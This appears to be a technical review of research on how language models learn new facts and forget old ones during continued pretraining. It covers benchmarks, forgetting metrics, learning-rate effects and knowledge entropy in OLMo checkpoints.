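Forward transfer measures how well the model learns new facts. Backward transfer measures what happens to earlier ones, and is negative when the model forgets them. The other measure, Knowledge Gap, is the distance between the model's input vectors for a text and its encoder's output vectors. A smaller distance is supposed to mean better knowledge, but the measure doesn't work well. K-Adapter and Modular leave the encoder frozen, so they have exactly the same gap as the original model, however much they learned. Knowledge distillation had the smallest gap but the lowest exact-match score (7.09%) of all the trained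 models on the stream without repeats.

### Ten years of web crawls

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour et al., 2025) is by far the largest of these benchmarks, with up to 2.9 trillion tokens. Its text comes from 114 releases of Common Crawl, a free archive that takes a new sample of the web roughly every month. The releases run from May 2013 to July 2024. In the larger runs, a 3-billion-parameter model trains on 110 billion tokens from the first month and then on about 2.9 billion in each of the 113 updates that follow.

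After each update, Li and colleagues measure the model's perplexity on held-out pages from every month, past and future. They subtract the score of a model trained from scratch on all the months together, because some months are harder to predict than others. The average difference over months the model has already trained on measures forgetting, and the average over each model's current month measures learning.

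| Method (3-billion-parameter model) | Earlier months | Current month | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 440 billion |
| Half new text, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 440 billion |
| Half replay, with a peak learning rate that falls from update to update | −0.002 | 0.016 | 440 billion |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 1,160 billion |

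The numbers are differences in log-perplexity, so 0.082 means a perplexity about 8.5% higher than that of the model trained on everything. With half its training data replayed from earlier periods and a decreasing peak learning rate, the model did as well as periodically retrained models on old pages and better on current ones, using 2.6 times less computation.

Replay helped on mathematics questions and on the documentation of NumPy, a programming library that has existed for decades, but it made the model worse on PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because much of the replayed text is older than the library. On a set of changed and unchanged Wikipedia facts that extends TemporalWiki from four months to ten years, models without replay did about as well as those with it. Their performance on a given month's facts often peaked years after they had trained on that month's crawl.

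All time-based scores in TiC-LM are perplexities. Li and colleagues tried counting correct answers instead, but the results were too noisy to tell the methods apart. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how well a model predicts old and new web pages than of which facts it could state if asked.

### Six models and the daily news

Öncel and colleagues count answers in their September 2026 study. Of their six models, Gemma 3 1B has a knowledge cutoff of August 2024, and the other five, from the OLMo2 and Llama families, have a cutoff of December 2023.

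The training text comes from FineWeb-Edu, a subset of Common Crawl filtered for educational pages. The crawls run from March 2024 to June 2025 for five models and start in mid-August 2024 for Gemma. The main corpus holds the 6 billion tokens with the highest quality ratings. A broader 40-billion-token corpus gave no extra benefit to Gemma or the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and only a little to OLMo2 1B.

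The questions come from Daily Oracle, which Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) designed in *Are LLMs Prescient?* to keep producing new questions. A language model summarises each day's news articles and extracts one key point about an event new that day. If an article only discusses an ongoing topic, the model must answer that there is no new event. The key points become true-or-false and four-option multiple-choice questions. Öncel and colleagues use about 35,000 of them, from January 2020 to June 2025, and split them at each model's cutoff.

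Their main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, such as "yes" and "no". A model that says "yes" to everything gets 50% accuracy on a balanced set but a macro-F1 of only 0.33. Five of the six models improved on both sides of the cutoff, while the smallest Llama lost 0.01 on each. The average gain over all six was 0.043 after the cutoff and 0.027 before it.

Some models' scores barely change. The before-cutoff gain of Llama 3.1 8B rounds to 0.00, and its after-cutoff gain is 0.02. When Öncel and colleagues retrained two other models with the same settings, the after-cutoff scores moved by up to 0.015. The comparison also favours the updated models, because it uses the best version of each from a search over as many as nine learning rates. The gains of 0.09 for OLMo2 7B and 0.07 for Gemma are too large to be explained by these two effects.

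Models seem to gain less the more heavily their developers had already trained them. OLMo2 7B, which was trained on about 555 tokens per parameter, gained the most, while the smallest Llama, trained on about 7,260, got worse. Llama 3.1 8B does not fit the pattern, and the correlation across the six models is not statistically significant.

The table shows how many true-or-false answers changed, as a percentage of all questions of that kind.

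| Model | Before cutoff: gained | Before cutoff: lost | After cutoff: gained | After cutoff: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | 25.3 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| OLMo2 1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | 21.5 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 11.8 |

Every model, including those whose total improved, lost many answers it used to get right. Some of these losses come from guessing. A model that guessed at random before and after the update would gain 25% of true-or-false questions and lose 25% without learning or forgetting anything. The counts for OLMo2 7B also imply that accuracy before the cutoff rose by 16.7 points, but the paper's accuracy table shows a rise from 62% to 69%. The counts may come from a different run or subset of questions, and they are best treated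 as approximate.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning facts. Gemma's accuracy on true-or-false questions about facts from after its cutoff rose from 56% to 60%, while its macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60. Much of the macro-F1 gain must come from answering "yes" and "no" in better proportion.

Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the last crawl in the training text, so that text can't have contained the answers. Five of six models still improved, and the average gain across the six was 0.028. The researchers take this as evidence that the models gained up-to-date knowledge and reasoning and did not just memorise articles. But 0.028 is about two-thirds of the headline gain of 0.043, so some of the headline gain is probably a general improvement at answering questions about recent news.

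The update had little effect on the models' general ability. Across 13 standard tests, each model's average score stayed within 0.01 of the original, and the largest drop on a single test was 0.06, on a set of common-sense questions. The gains remained after later fine-tuning on instructions.

### Old pages in new crawls

Most of these models got slightly better at questions about earlier years, although a model that trains only on text from after its cutoff would normally be expected to get worse at them. Öncel and colleagues think the main reason for the improvement is that the new crawls contain many old pages.

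Common Crawl revisits many of the same addresses. In the crawls used here, only 30–40% of the addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl, and the rest led to pages that may or may not have changed. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page the model had trained on in the 2022 text could appear again in the 2024 text, which adds unintended replay to the training run.

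This makes it hard to treat the result as evidence that continued pretraining doesn't cause forgetting, because hidden replay may have protected the old facts. Öncel and colleagues raise this objection themselves and give two answers. First, without the original corpus, nobody can work out exactly which pages in a new crawl are new to the model. Second, when the makers of FineWeb removed duplicates across crawls, they got worse models, because the remaining text had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. A developer who updates a model on web text will therefore get the overlap, and they conclude that catastrophic forgetting is a product of experiments in which old and new text don't overlap.

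The reply makes a good case that the experiment reflects practice, but it doesn't show that the re-crawled pages caused the result, because no run in the study left them out. A cleaner test looks possible even without the original corpus. Common Crawl keeps statistics on which addresses are new, so a researcher could train the same model only on pages crawled for the first time and compare the results. Some of those pages would repeat old facts, but the overlap would be much smaller.

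The other benchmarks offer some indirect evidence. The two Wikipedia benchmarks remove unchanged text by design, and plain training on them led to forgetting. TiC-LM is harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues also removed duplicates only within each month, so their new crawls contain old pages too, yet their models forgot older crawls badly without replay. Several differences might explain this. Their models went through 113 updates over ten years, and the score covers every token on a page, including layout and style. Replay made little difference on the Wikipedia facts, where the re-crawled pages may have been enough to limit forgetting.

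Öncel and colleagues also found that the result held up under repeated updates. They split the new text into three half-year pieces and trained Llama 3.2 3B on each in turn. The model's macro-F1 on questions from before 2024 was 0.536 at the start and 0.535 after the third update. On questions from the first half of 2025, it rose from 0.507 to 0.589, compared with 0.591 for a model trained on all the text at once. In the 2021 experiment, where all the news was new, the second update made every method forget more old facts.

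### Twenty invented facts, one at a time

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) uses invented facts, which avoids the overlap between old and new text. It is the source of the Qwen3 experiment mentioned above. One of its facts is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The held-out questions test whether the model can recall the fact, recognise it in other words, apply it, combine it with something else it knows, and contrast it with ordinary metals. One application question is how to make solid Zorvathine liquid.

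Each fact gets its own short training run, and its changes become part of the model before the next fact arrives. In the main comparison, the 4-billion-parameter model trains with LoRA on one of two kinds of text:

- repeated statements, in which the same sentence appears over and over in two formats
- varied examples, in which 24 different texts reword the fact, ask about it or draw a consequence from it.

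O'Neill and colleagues score answers in two ways. The strict score counts only the exact conclusion the question asks for, while the lenient score counts any answer that contains the fact. Right after training on repeated statements, the lenient score was 26 to 28 points higher than the strict one, so the model could often recite a fact that it couldn't use. When the training examples were varied, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

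After training on all twenty facts, the model given repeated statements correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen under strict grading, compared with 46% for the model given varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%, respectively.

In a follow-up, the researchers taught the model one fact, then ten more, and varied the kind of text used at each stage. The text used for the first fact hardly affected how well the model remembered it, but the text used for the later facts did. The model correctly answered 8–9% of the questions about the first fact when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44–48% when they came as varied examples.

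Part of this may be due to how far the weights moved. Training for 24 steps on one sentence changes the weights more than 24 steps on varied texts, and the experiment doesn't control for that difference. The facts also contradict what the model had already learned about the world. The varied training lowered the model's average score on a set of unrelated tasks from 81% to 62% after twenty facts.

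The forgotten facts had not disappeared completely. O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of each fact before it learned the fact, just after, and at the end. In 54 cases, all trained on repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact, yet in the median case 69% of the original increase in log-probability remained. About two-thirds of the model's wrong answers to these questions contained material from a fact it had learned later.

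### Recognising a fact without being able to state it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts, each in ten wordings. It then tested every fact with two kinds of question. A generation question asks for the answer ("What is the cure for this disease?"). A verification question offers an answer and asks whether it is right, and the score counts both accepting the true answer and rejecting a false one.

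Every model learned to verify facts before it could generate them. For part of the training, a model could reliably confirm a fact that it almost never produced. This gap was not visible in the loss, which can fall steadily throughout. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification fell more slowly and levelled off well above it, especially in the larger models.

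Davidson and colleagues next changed the answer to each fact and continued training on the new version. The models switched cleanly to producing the new answer, but when asked, they confirmed both the new answer and the old one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. A test that only prompts for the answer would show a perfect update. The training text never stated that the old answer was wrong, and news articles rarely do either.

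Similar patterns appear in much larger models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 got 50% right, but when shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of false ones. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models the wrong song for a given rank and week on Billboard's weekly song chart. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that rank the week before or after than at rejecting another top-ten song.

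The 2021 probes and EvolvingQA require the model to produce an answer, while Daily Oracle only requires it to judge a statement or pick one of four options. A model's ability to recognize a correct answer holds up better under later training than its ability to produce one, so the mild forgetting in the study by Öncel and colleagues may be partly due to the question format as well as the re-crawled pages. The two explanations are hard to separate without asking the same questions in both formats.

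An average score also hides when the forgetting happens. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetBench*, feed a model a long sequence of edits, each changing one made-up fact, and test all the earlier ones at regular intervals. They define a fact's age as the number of edits since the model learned it. From this they draw a forgetting curve:

F(Δ) = share of facts of age Δ that the model still answers correctly

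The half-life is the first age at which F falls to half of F(0). If a model answers 80% of facts correctly straight after an edit and 40% after 30 more edits, its half-life is 30 edits. Gu and colleagues apply this measure to methods that edit facts directly, but it isn't specific to editing and would also suit a series of training runs.

### Real news or invented facts

A developer would update a model with real dated text, which includes repetition, old pages and badly written articles. This makes it the right material for measuring how much a realistic update helps or harms. But nobody controls how often the model sees each fact in the old or new text, so it is hard to say why the model learned one fact and missed another.

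Questions about real facts also become outdated as tests. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out that a question about the change from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak does not test a model that has already read about it. Daily Oracle avoids this by producing new questions every day, but models with different training cutoffs then get different questions about different events.

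Invented facts allow exact control, but the usual kind may contradict what the model knows. Zheng and colleagues cite a benchmark that moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, which makes it unclear whether the country could win a European football championship. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on similar changes to well-known facts, it answered only 18% of questions about related facts correctly. The Zorvathine experiment has the same weakness, since it describes a metal that melts when cooled, and the oddness of its facts may have caused some of the forgetting.

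The ParallelEvents benchmark consists of invented but plausible events for 2030 to 2035, such as elections, typhoons and a football World Cup. Language models wrote the events, and human reviewers checked them for consistency and corrected about 35% of the entities, such as people and places. The facts fit together, so a typhoon's wind speed matches the damage it does, and some questions are about its consequences. For training, a language model rewrites the facts as news articles of about 1,000 words. These articles are much closer to the text of a real update than one sentence repeated 24 times, although each invented event still gets far more deliberate coverage than most real ones do.

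## What happens when one experiment varies learning rate, batch size and epochs?

Most of the experiments above fixed the training settings and compared methods, models or kinds of text. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) varied the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs within one CKL experiment. Kim and Lee's group is different from the Kim and colleagues who built EvolvingQA. Joel Jang, first author of the 2021 benchmark, co-wrote the paper, and the group gave a talk on it at ICLR in April 2025.

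The experiment mainly tested whether a model gets worse at learning new facts the longer it is pretrained. The researchers varied learning rate, batch size and epochs to check that the answer did not depend on one particular choice. The results are therefore better evidence of how models with more and less pretraining compare under each setting than of which setting is best.

### One update, many starting points

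A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Researchers rarely have access to a large model's checkpoints, but OLMo's developers released hundreds of them, along with the training data and code (*OLMo*, 2024). Kim, Lee and colleagues took checkpoints of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models from different stages of pretraining and gave each the same update.

The update consists of 204,800 texts from either PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, or C4, the web corpus used to train T5. The researchers added 130 passages about invented things and tested the model on those passages. They inserted 70 of them ten times each and the other 60 once, for a total of 760 insertions. The model therefore has to retain a few invented facts while training on a much larger amount of other text.

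Nothing in this experiment's update contradicts what the model learned before, so the results cover new facts and general ability but not the replacement of outdated answers.

### The Fictional Knowledge dataset

The invented passages come from Fictional Knowledge, a dataset that Chang, Park and colleagues built for *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They gave GPT-4 short definitions based on Wikipedia and asked it to write more than 20 sentences in the same manner about something that doesn't exist. The original set has 120 passages, including one about the fortieth government of Mars, led by Prime Minister Zorgon with Calidus as deputy.

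Each passage has 15 probes, five of each kind:

- A memorization probe is a sentence copied from the passage. The model sees everything except the last few words, the target span, and must predict those. In one of them the target is "Zorgon's leadership", under which Mars went through a political reform.
- A semantic probe rewords the same sentence and keeps the target.
- A compositional probe is meant to require combining several sentences of the passage.

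A model that has only memorised the text should do well on the first kind of probe and badly on the other two. In practice the kinds overlap. For example, one published compositional probe is about the Zorgon-Calidus government speeding up the transitional phase of Martian democracy, which a single sentence of the passage already states in slightly different words.

Some targets can also be predicted with hardly any knowledge of the passage. One probe ends with "Mars' inhabitants", after a sentence about Zorgon taking steps to ensure somebody's wellbeing. GPT-4 checked the compositional probes using a prompt with two worked examples, the second of which explains why a question is sound but then labels it unsound. The dataset of 1,800 probes is still usable, but a gain on it reflects a mixture of learning facts, names and the style of these passages.

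### What a log-probability probe measures

The probes don't ask the model to produce an answer. The researchers feed it the start of the sentence and read off the probability it assigns to the target span. For a target of n tokens, that is the product of the probabilities of each token given everything before it:

P(target) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The log-probability of a target is the logarithm of the product of its token probabilities. If the model gives the first token of a two-token target a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.5, the product is 0.05 and its natural logarithm is about −3.0. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and the closer they are to zero, the more probable the target is under the model.

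The advantage of log-probability is that it can change after a single exposure to a passage, whereas an exact-match test like the 2021 benchmark shows no improvement until the model's output is completely right. But a large gain in log-probability can still be useless to anyone asking the model a question. If it rises from −10 to −8, the target becomes more than seven times as likely, but its probability is still only about 0.03%. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test what their models generate.

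The score also depends only on the probability of the right answer. The probability of the right answer, "Zorgon's leadership", may rise while that of a wrong answer, "Calidus's leadership", rises by more. To avoid this problem, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. If the right answer scores higher than three of four wrong answers, the model's knowledge score for that question is 0.75.

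Their experiments also show that a model's scores for answers can differ greatly from what it generates. They asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet on 9% of the questions, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model never generated it. The classifier used more than output probabilities, and on average it found about 40% more knowledge than any score based on those probabilities alone. Log-probabilities are therefore weak evidence of whether a model lacks a fact or can use it.

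### The two scores

Kim, Lee and colleagues reduce each run to two numbers. Let K be the average log-probability over the probes for the invented facts, and P the average performance on six downstream tasks, which are standard tests of general ability. Then

acquisition = (K after − K before) ÷ |K before|

forgetting = (P before − P after) ÷ P before

A rise in K from −10 to −8 counts as an acquisition of 0.2. The paper omits the absolute value from the first formula, which would make every gain negative because K is negative, but its discussion of the results makes the intended meaning clear.

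Both scores are relative, which affects comparisons between checkpoints. The division probably doesn't cause the decline in acquisition that the paper reports. A late checkpoint predicts text better, so its K should start closer to zero, and dividing the same gain by a smaller number gives a higher score.

The forgetting score is more of a problem, because later checkpoints start with higher accuracy. If an early checkpoint falls from 40% to 36% on a four-option test and a late one falls from 60% to 51%, the formula gives 0.10 and 0.15. But a model that guesses gets 25%, and measured from there the early checkpoint lost 4 of its 15 points and the late one 9 of its 35, about a quarter in both cases. Forgetting also means something different here than in the 2021 benchmark, which tested specific old facts. A model could forget many of those facts without doing much worse on the six general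 tests used here.

### The runs with different settings

In the appendix, the researchers repeat the experiment on the 1-billion-parameter model with batch sizes of 128 and 2,048, learning rates of 1e-4, 4e-4 and 1e-3 (0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.001), and one or three epochs. The steps follow from the formula given earlier:

- batch size 128: 204,800 ÷ 128 = 1,600 steps per epoch, or 4,800 for three epochs
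- batch size 2,048: 204,800 ÷ 2,048 = 100 steps per epoch, or 300 for three epochs

So the smaller batch size takes 16 times as many steps. With AdamW, which OLMo's developers used, each weight typically moves by no more than roughly the learning rate at each step. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps therefore gives a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move in a run, ignoring warmup and decay. The table lists this calculated ceiling for every combination of settings and contains no experimental results.

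| Learning rate | Batch 128, one epoch | Batch 128, three epochs | Batch 2,048, one epoch | Batch 2,048, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-4 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4e-4 | 0.64 | 1.92 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 1e-3 | 1.60 | 4.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

For one epoch, even the highest learning rate at the large batch size allows less movement (0.10) than the lowest rate at the small batch size (0.16). A difference between the two batch sizes could come from gradient averaging, the far fewer steps at the large batch size, or both, and this design can't separate them. The learning rate comparison is cleaner because the number of steps stays the same.

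At learning rates of 4e-4 and 1e-3, later pretraining checkpoints gained less on the invented facts and lost more on the six tasks than earlier ones. At 1e-4, later checkpoints gained almost as much as earlier ones but still lost more on the six tasks.

The gap in acquisition between early and late checkpoints nearly closes only at a learning rate of 1e-4, the only rate tested that is below what every checkpoint had just been using. OLMo's developers lowered the learning rate during pretraining. According to Chang and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter model was training at 0.000398 after about 170 billion tokens and at 0.000230 after 1.5 trillion. An update with a peak of 4e-4 therefore keeps the rate about the same for an early checkpoint but nearly doubles it for a late one, and a peak of 1e-3 more than quadruples the late checkpoint's last rate. Some of the decline in acquisition at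 higher rates may therefore come from raising the learning rate again late in training, and not from a lost capacity to learn. The experiment can't settle this because it gives all checkpoints the same rate. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which studies fine-tuning instead of CKL, tunes the rate separately for each checkpoint.

**Epochs.** After three epochs of training, late checkpoints still learned less and forgot more than early ones. If they were only slower learners, one would expect the extra passes to help them catch up, since three epochs at the small batch size is 4,800 steps, three times as many as one epoch.

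**Batch size.** With a batch of 2,048, the run from the last checkpoint collapsed. Kim, Lee and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the short warmup. If warmup takes a fixed share of the run, such as a tenth, it lasts 160 steps at batch size 128 but only 10 at batch size 2,048. AdamW needs some steps to estimate how large each weight's gradient usually is, and large updates before then can damage the model. The table above also supports this explanation, since a run of 100 steps leaves little time for gradual damage. The collapse is therefore due to the schedule and shouldn't count as evidence that large batches cause forgetting or that old models can't learn from them.

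Batch size also changes how many steps separate the repetitions of a passage and how much weight each one has. If the ten insertions are evenly spaced over one epoch, they come 160 steps apart at batch size 128 and 10 steps apart at 2,048, with 20,480 texts in between either way. At the larger batch size, each insertion has a sixteenth as much weight in its step as at the smaller one, but there are far fewer updates between insertions in which the model could lose what it has just learned. Chang and colleagues tested batch size directly in their pretraining study.

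### Knowledge entropy

To explain why late checkpoints learn less, the researchers look at the feed-forward layers, using the key-value interpretation described at the start. They call the values "memory vectors" and the filtered scores that multiply them "coefficients". They then examine how evenly a model uses its memory vectors.

They run ordinary text through the model and convert the coefficients at each token into shares that add up to 1. Averaging over all tokens gives each memory vector i in layer l an average share cᵢ. The layer's entropy, and the knowledge entropy of the whole model, are

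H(layer l) = −Σᵢ cᵢ log cᵢ

H(model) = sum of H over all layers

If a layer has four memory vectors and the model uses them equally, each has a share of 0.25 and the entropy is log 4, about 1.39. If one has a share of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of vectors in use, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

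Knowledge entropy is computed after the averaging, so it measures the range of vectors that a model uses across a whole body of text. A model that uses one vector per token, but a different one for each kind of text, would still have high knowledge entropy.

Knowledge entropy fell consistently during pretraining. Across checkpoints, it correlated at 0.94 with acquisition and −0.96 with forgetting, so checkpoints that used a wider range of vectors tended to learn more and forget less. The proposed explanation is that new knowledge is stored in whichever vectors are active, so a model that relies on only a few keeps overwriting vectors that already hold old knowledge.

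These very high correlations are less informative than they look. All the checkpoints come from successive points in a training run, and any two quantities that move steadily in one direction during the run will correlate strongly. The number of tokens seen and the decaying learning rate would also correlate strongly with forgetting. One would expect a correlation of −0.96 if knowledge entropy caused forgetting, but also if both simply changed as training progressed.

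### Waking up inactive memory vectors

The researchers therefore tried to change the entropy directly. They found the memory vectors with the lowest average coefficients, scaled up the weights that determine those coefficients to make the vectors more active, and trained the model on the new text as before. The altered model learned more of the invented facts and forgot less.

This is better evidence than the correlation because the model's age stays the same and only the vectors' activity changes. It shows that their activity can affect learning and forgetting, at least in OLMo.

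The boosting experiment doesn't establish that falling entropy is the main reason late checkpoints learn less, because boosting a coefficient does more than make the model use its memory vectors more evenly. A memory vector contributes to the output in proportion to its coefficient, so the same small change to the vector changes the output more when the coefficient is larger. With plain gradient descent, the vector's gradient is larger too. Boosting therefore works partly like a higher learning rate for the inactive vectors alone, which might help even if entropy played no role. Showing that entropy accounts for the whole decline would require a boosted late checkpoint to learn and retain as well as an early checkpoint with the same entropy.

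The boost also alters a trained model before its update begins, because vectors that had contributed almost nothing now add to every output. This makes the procedure hard to recommend to developers as it stands. It is more useful as a clue about where an update damages the model.

### Which checkpoint to update

Kim, Lee and colleagues recommend starting an update from a mid-stage checkpoint as a compromise between general ability and ease of learning new facts. Early checkpoints learn new facts most easily but haven't had enough pretraining to be good language models. The final checkpoint has the best general ability but is the worst at learning new facts.

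Their account also explains why the ranking of checkpoints mostly survived the changes in settings. Knowledge entropy is a property of the checkpoint before the update starts. The starting checkpoint determines which memory vectors are active enough to be updated, while the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs determine how strongly the update changes the weights. Changing the settings would then raise or lower all the checkpoints' scores without reordering them. This fits the forgetting results, which held even at the lowest learning rate, but it fits the acquisition results less well, since the effect of pretraining stage on acquisition nearly vanished at 1e-4.

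Another measurement on the same family of models appears to conflict with this result. Chang and colleagues resumed OLMo's own pretraining and found that the immediate jump in log-probability after an exposure to a fact was about the same at early and late stages. They measured the peak just after the exposure, whereas the CKL experiment measured acquisition as what remained at the end of the run. Both findings can hold if late checkpoints learn a fact just as readily but lose it sooner.

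Other studies also found drawbacks to long pretraining. Öncel and colleagues saw smaller gains in most of the more heavily pretrained models they updated, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that increasing model size only delays the loss of plasticity.

Most developers would find this advice hard to follow, because ordinary open models are released only in finished form. OLMo is unusual in having public checkpoints from the middle of its pretraining. A company that trains its own model could keep a mid-stage copy for later updates, but it would then have to make up the general ability that the model gains in the second half of pretraining.

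## How does the learning rate affect new and old facts?

A higher learning rate usually makes a model learn more from the new text and forget more of what it knew. Above some rate, it learns less and still forgets more. That rate varies widely between experiments. In one sweep, T5 learned more new facts at a peak rate of 0.001 than at any lower rate. In another, 0.00001 was too high for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

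### Why larger steps disturb old facts more

Long pretraining leaves a model near a minimum of the loss on its old text. The slope there is close to zero, so moving the weights raises the old-text loss mainly because the surface curves upward. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise as

rise in old-text loss ≈ ½ × d² × κ

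Here d is the distance the update moves the weights, and κ is the curvature in the direction of the move, called sharpness. Under this formula, doubling the distance quadruples the forgetting. Over a fixed number of steps, a larger learning rate usually moves the weights further, so the model stores more of the new text and damages more of the old. The formula is approximate. In the paper's tests, it usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, and the error grew with the fine-tuning learning rate.

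Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that a low rate has an advantage that this formula alone does not predict when the low rate takes more steps and moves the model just as far. They fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters on dialogues at a range of rates and compared the runs at the same training loss, meaning that each had fitted the new text equally well. The runs at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the original model.

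Rofin and colleagues explain the effect of the learning rate by how efficiently each step lowers the loss. The change in the representations grows in proportion to the step size, but the reduction in loss grows more slowly because a long step partly overshoots. For example, suppose a step of size s changes the representations by s and lowers the loss by s − s²/2, in arbitrary units. A step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.18, so the representations change by about 1.1 units per unit of loss reduction. A step of 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, so they change by 2 units per unit of loss reduction. In the real runs, most of the difference between learning rates arose in the early steps.

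### T5 at four learning rates

Jang and colleagues ran the first learning-rate sweep on a CKL benchmark in 2021. They repeated the single 5,000-step update described earlier, which used a tenth of the news, and changed only the peak learning rate. New facts here are those in NewLAMA-Easy, and FUAR leaves out changed facts.

| Method | Peak learning rate | Old facts | New facts | FUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
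| Before the update | n/a | 24.17 | 8.9 | n/a |
| Plain training | 1e-5 | 19.15 | 13.56 | 1.08 |
| Plain training | 1e-4 | 17.45 | 15.21 | 1.06 |
| Plain training | 5e-4 | 14.88 | 15.89 | 1.33 |
| Plain training | 1e-3 | 11.19 | 18.77 | 1.32 |
| K-Adapter, k = 2 | 1e-4 | 19.93 | 14.93 | 0.70 |
| K-Adapter, k = 2 | 1e-3 | 16.46 | 19.59 | 0.72 |

The ratio for plain training at the highest rate is

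FUAR = (24.17 − 11.19) ÷ (18.77 − 8.9) = 12.98 ÷ 9.87 = 1.32

Raising the learning rate a hundredfold roughly doubled the gain on new facts, from 4.66 to 9.87 points, and multiplied the drop on old facts by 2.6, from 5.02 to 12.98 points. Under plain training, the model lost at least one point on old facts for every point it gained on new ones, whatever the rate.

Jang and colleagues point out that FUAR is lowest at 1e-4 and conclude that there is no rule of thumb for choosing the learning rate. But the difference between 1.06 and 1.08 is too small to mean anything, because the paper's two results for one setting differ by more. For plain training at 1e-3 on the same tenth of the news, FUAR is 1.32 in the learning-rate comparison and 1.53 in the comparison of one update with two. The old-fact score is 11.19 in the first and 11.86 in the second.

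The two ratios differ partly because the 1.53 gives the earlier and later halves of the news equal weight, although they have different numbers of test sentences. Every new-fact score in the sweep is a multiple of 1/730, so the test evidently had 730 sentences, and the scores for the halves fit a split of 529 and 201. Pooling the halves gives the other run 127 correct sentences, or 17.4%, and lowers its ratio to 1.45. The model in the sweep got 137 right. The remaining difference presumably comes from random variation between training runs.

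K-Adapter's old-fact score at 1e-3 varied more, from 16.46 in the sweep to 18.16 in the other table. This 1.7-point difference is as large as the gap between plain training at 1e-5 and at 1e-4. On new facts, the scores at 1e-4 and 5e-4 differ by only five sentences. The sweep is good evidence that a much higher rate makes the model learn more new facts and forget more old ones, but it isn't enough to rank neighbouring rates.

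At a learning rate of 1e-3, K-Adapter learned about as much as plain training and kept 5 points more of the old facts. Plain training did not match that combination at any learning rate. Changing the learning rate therefore traded new facts against old ones, while K-Adapter's frozen encoder and added layers improved the trade-off itself.

### Raising the rate again for each new corpus

Most finished models ended pretraining at a low rate, so a developer who wants to re-warm one has to choose a new schedule. The usual one in pretraining is a short linear warmup followed by cosine decay:

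rate = floor + ½ × (peak − floor) × (1 + cos(π × p))

where p runs from 0 to 1 over the decay. With a peak of 3e-4 and a floor of 3e-5, the rate halfway through is 1.65e-4. Re-warming and re-decaying means running this schedule again from the start on the new corpus.

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, tested several peak learning rates on a 410-million-parameter model. Its developers had pretrained it on the Pile, a large English text collection, with a peak of 3e-4. The researchers then trained it on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources, with peaks of 1.5e-4, 3e-4 and 6e-4. Higher peaks gave a lower final loss on SlimPajama but a higher one on the Pile. Warmup lengths from 0.5% to 2% of the corpus made no lasting difference, and skipping warmup caused a temporary spike in the loss.

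They then repeated the procedure on 50 billion tokens of the Pile, so that the new text was the same kind as the old. Raising the learning rate still increased the loss on the Pile, and the models did not fully recover within that run. Some of the increase in loss that looks like forgetting therefore comes from raising the learning rate, regardless of what the new text contains.

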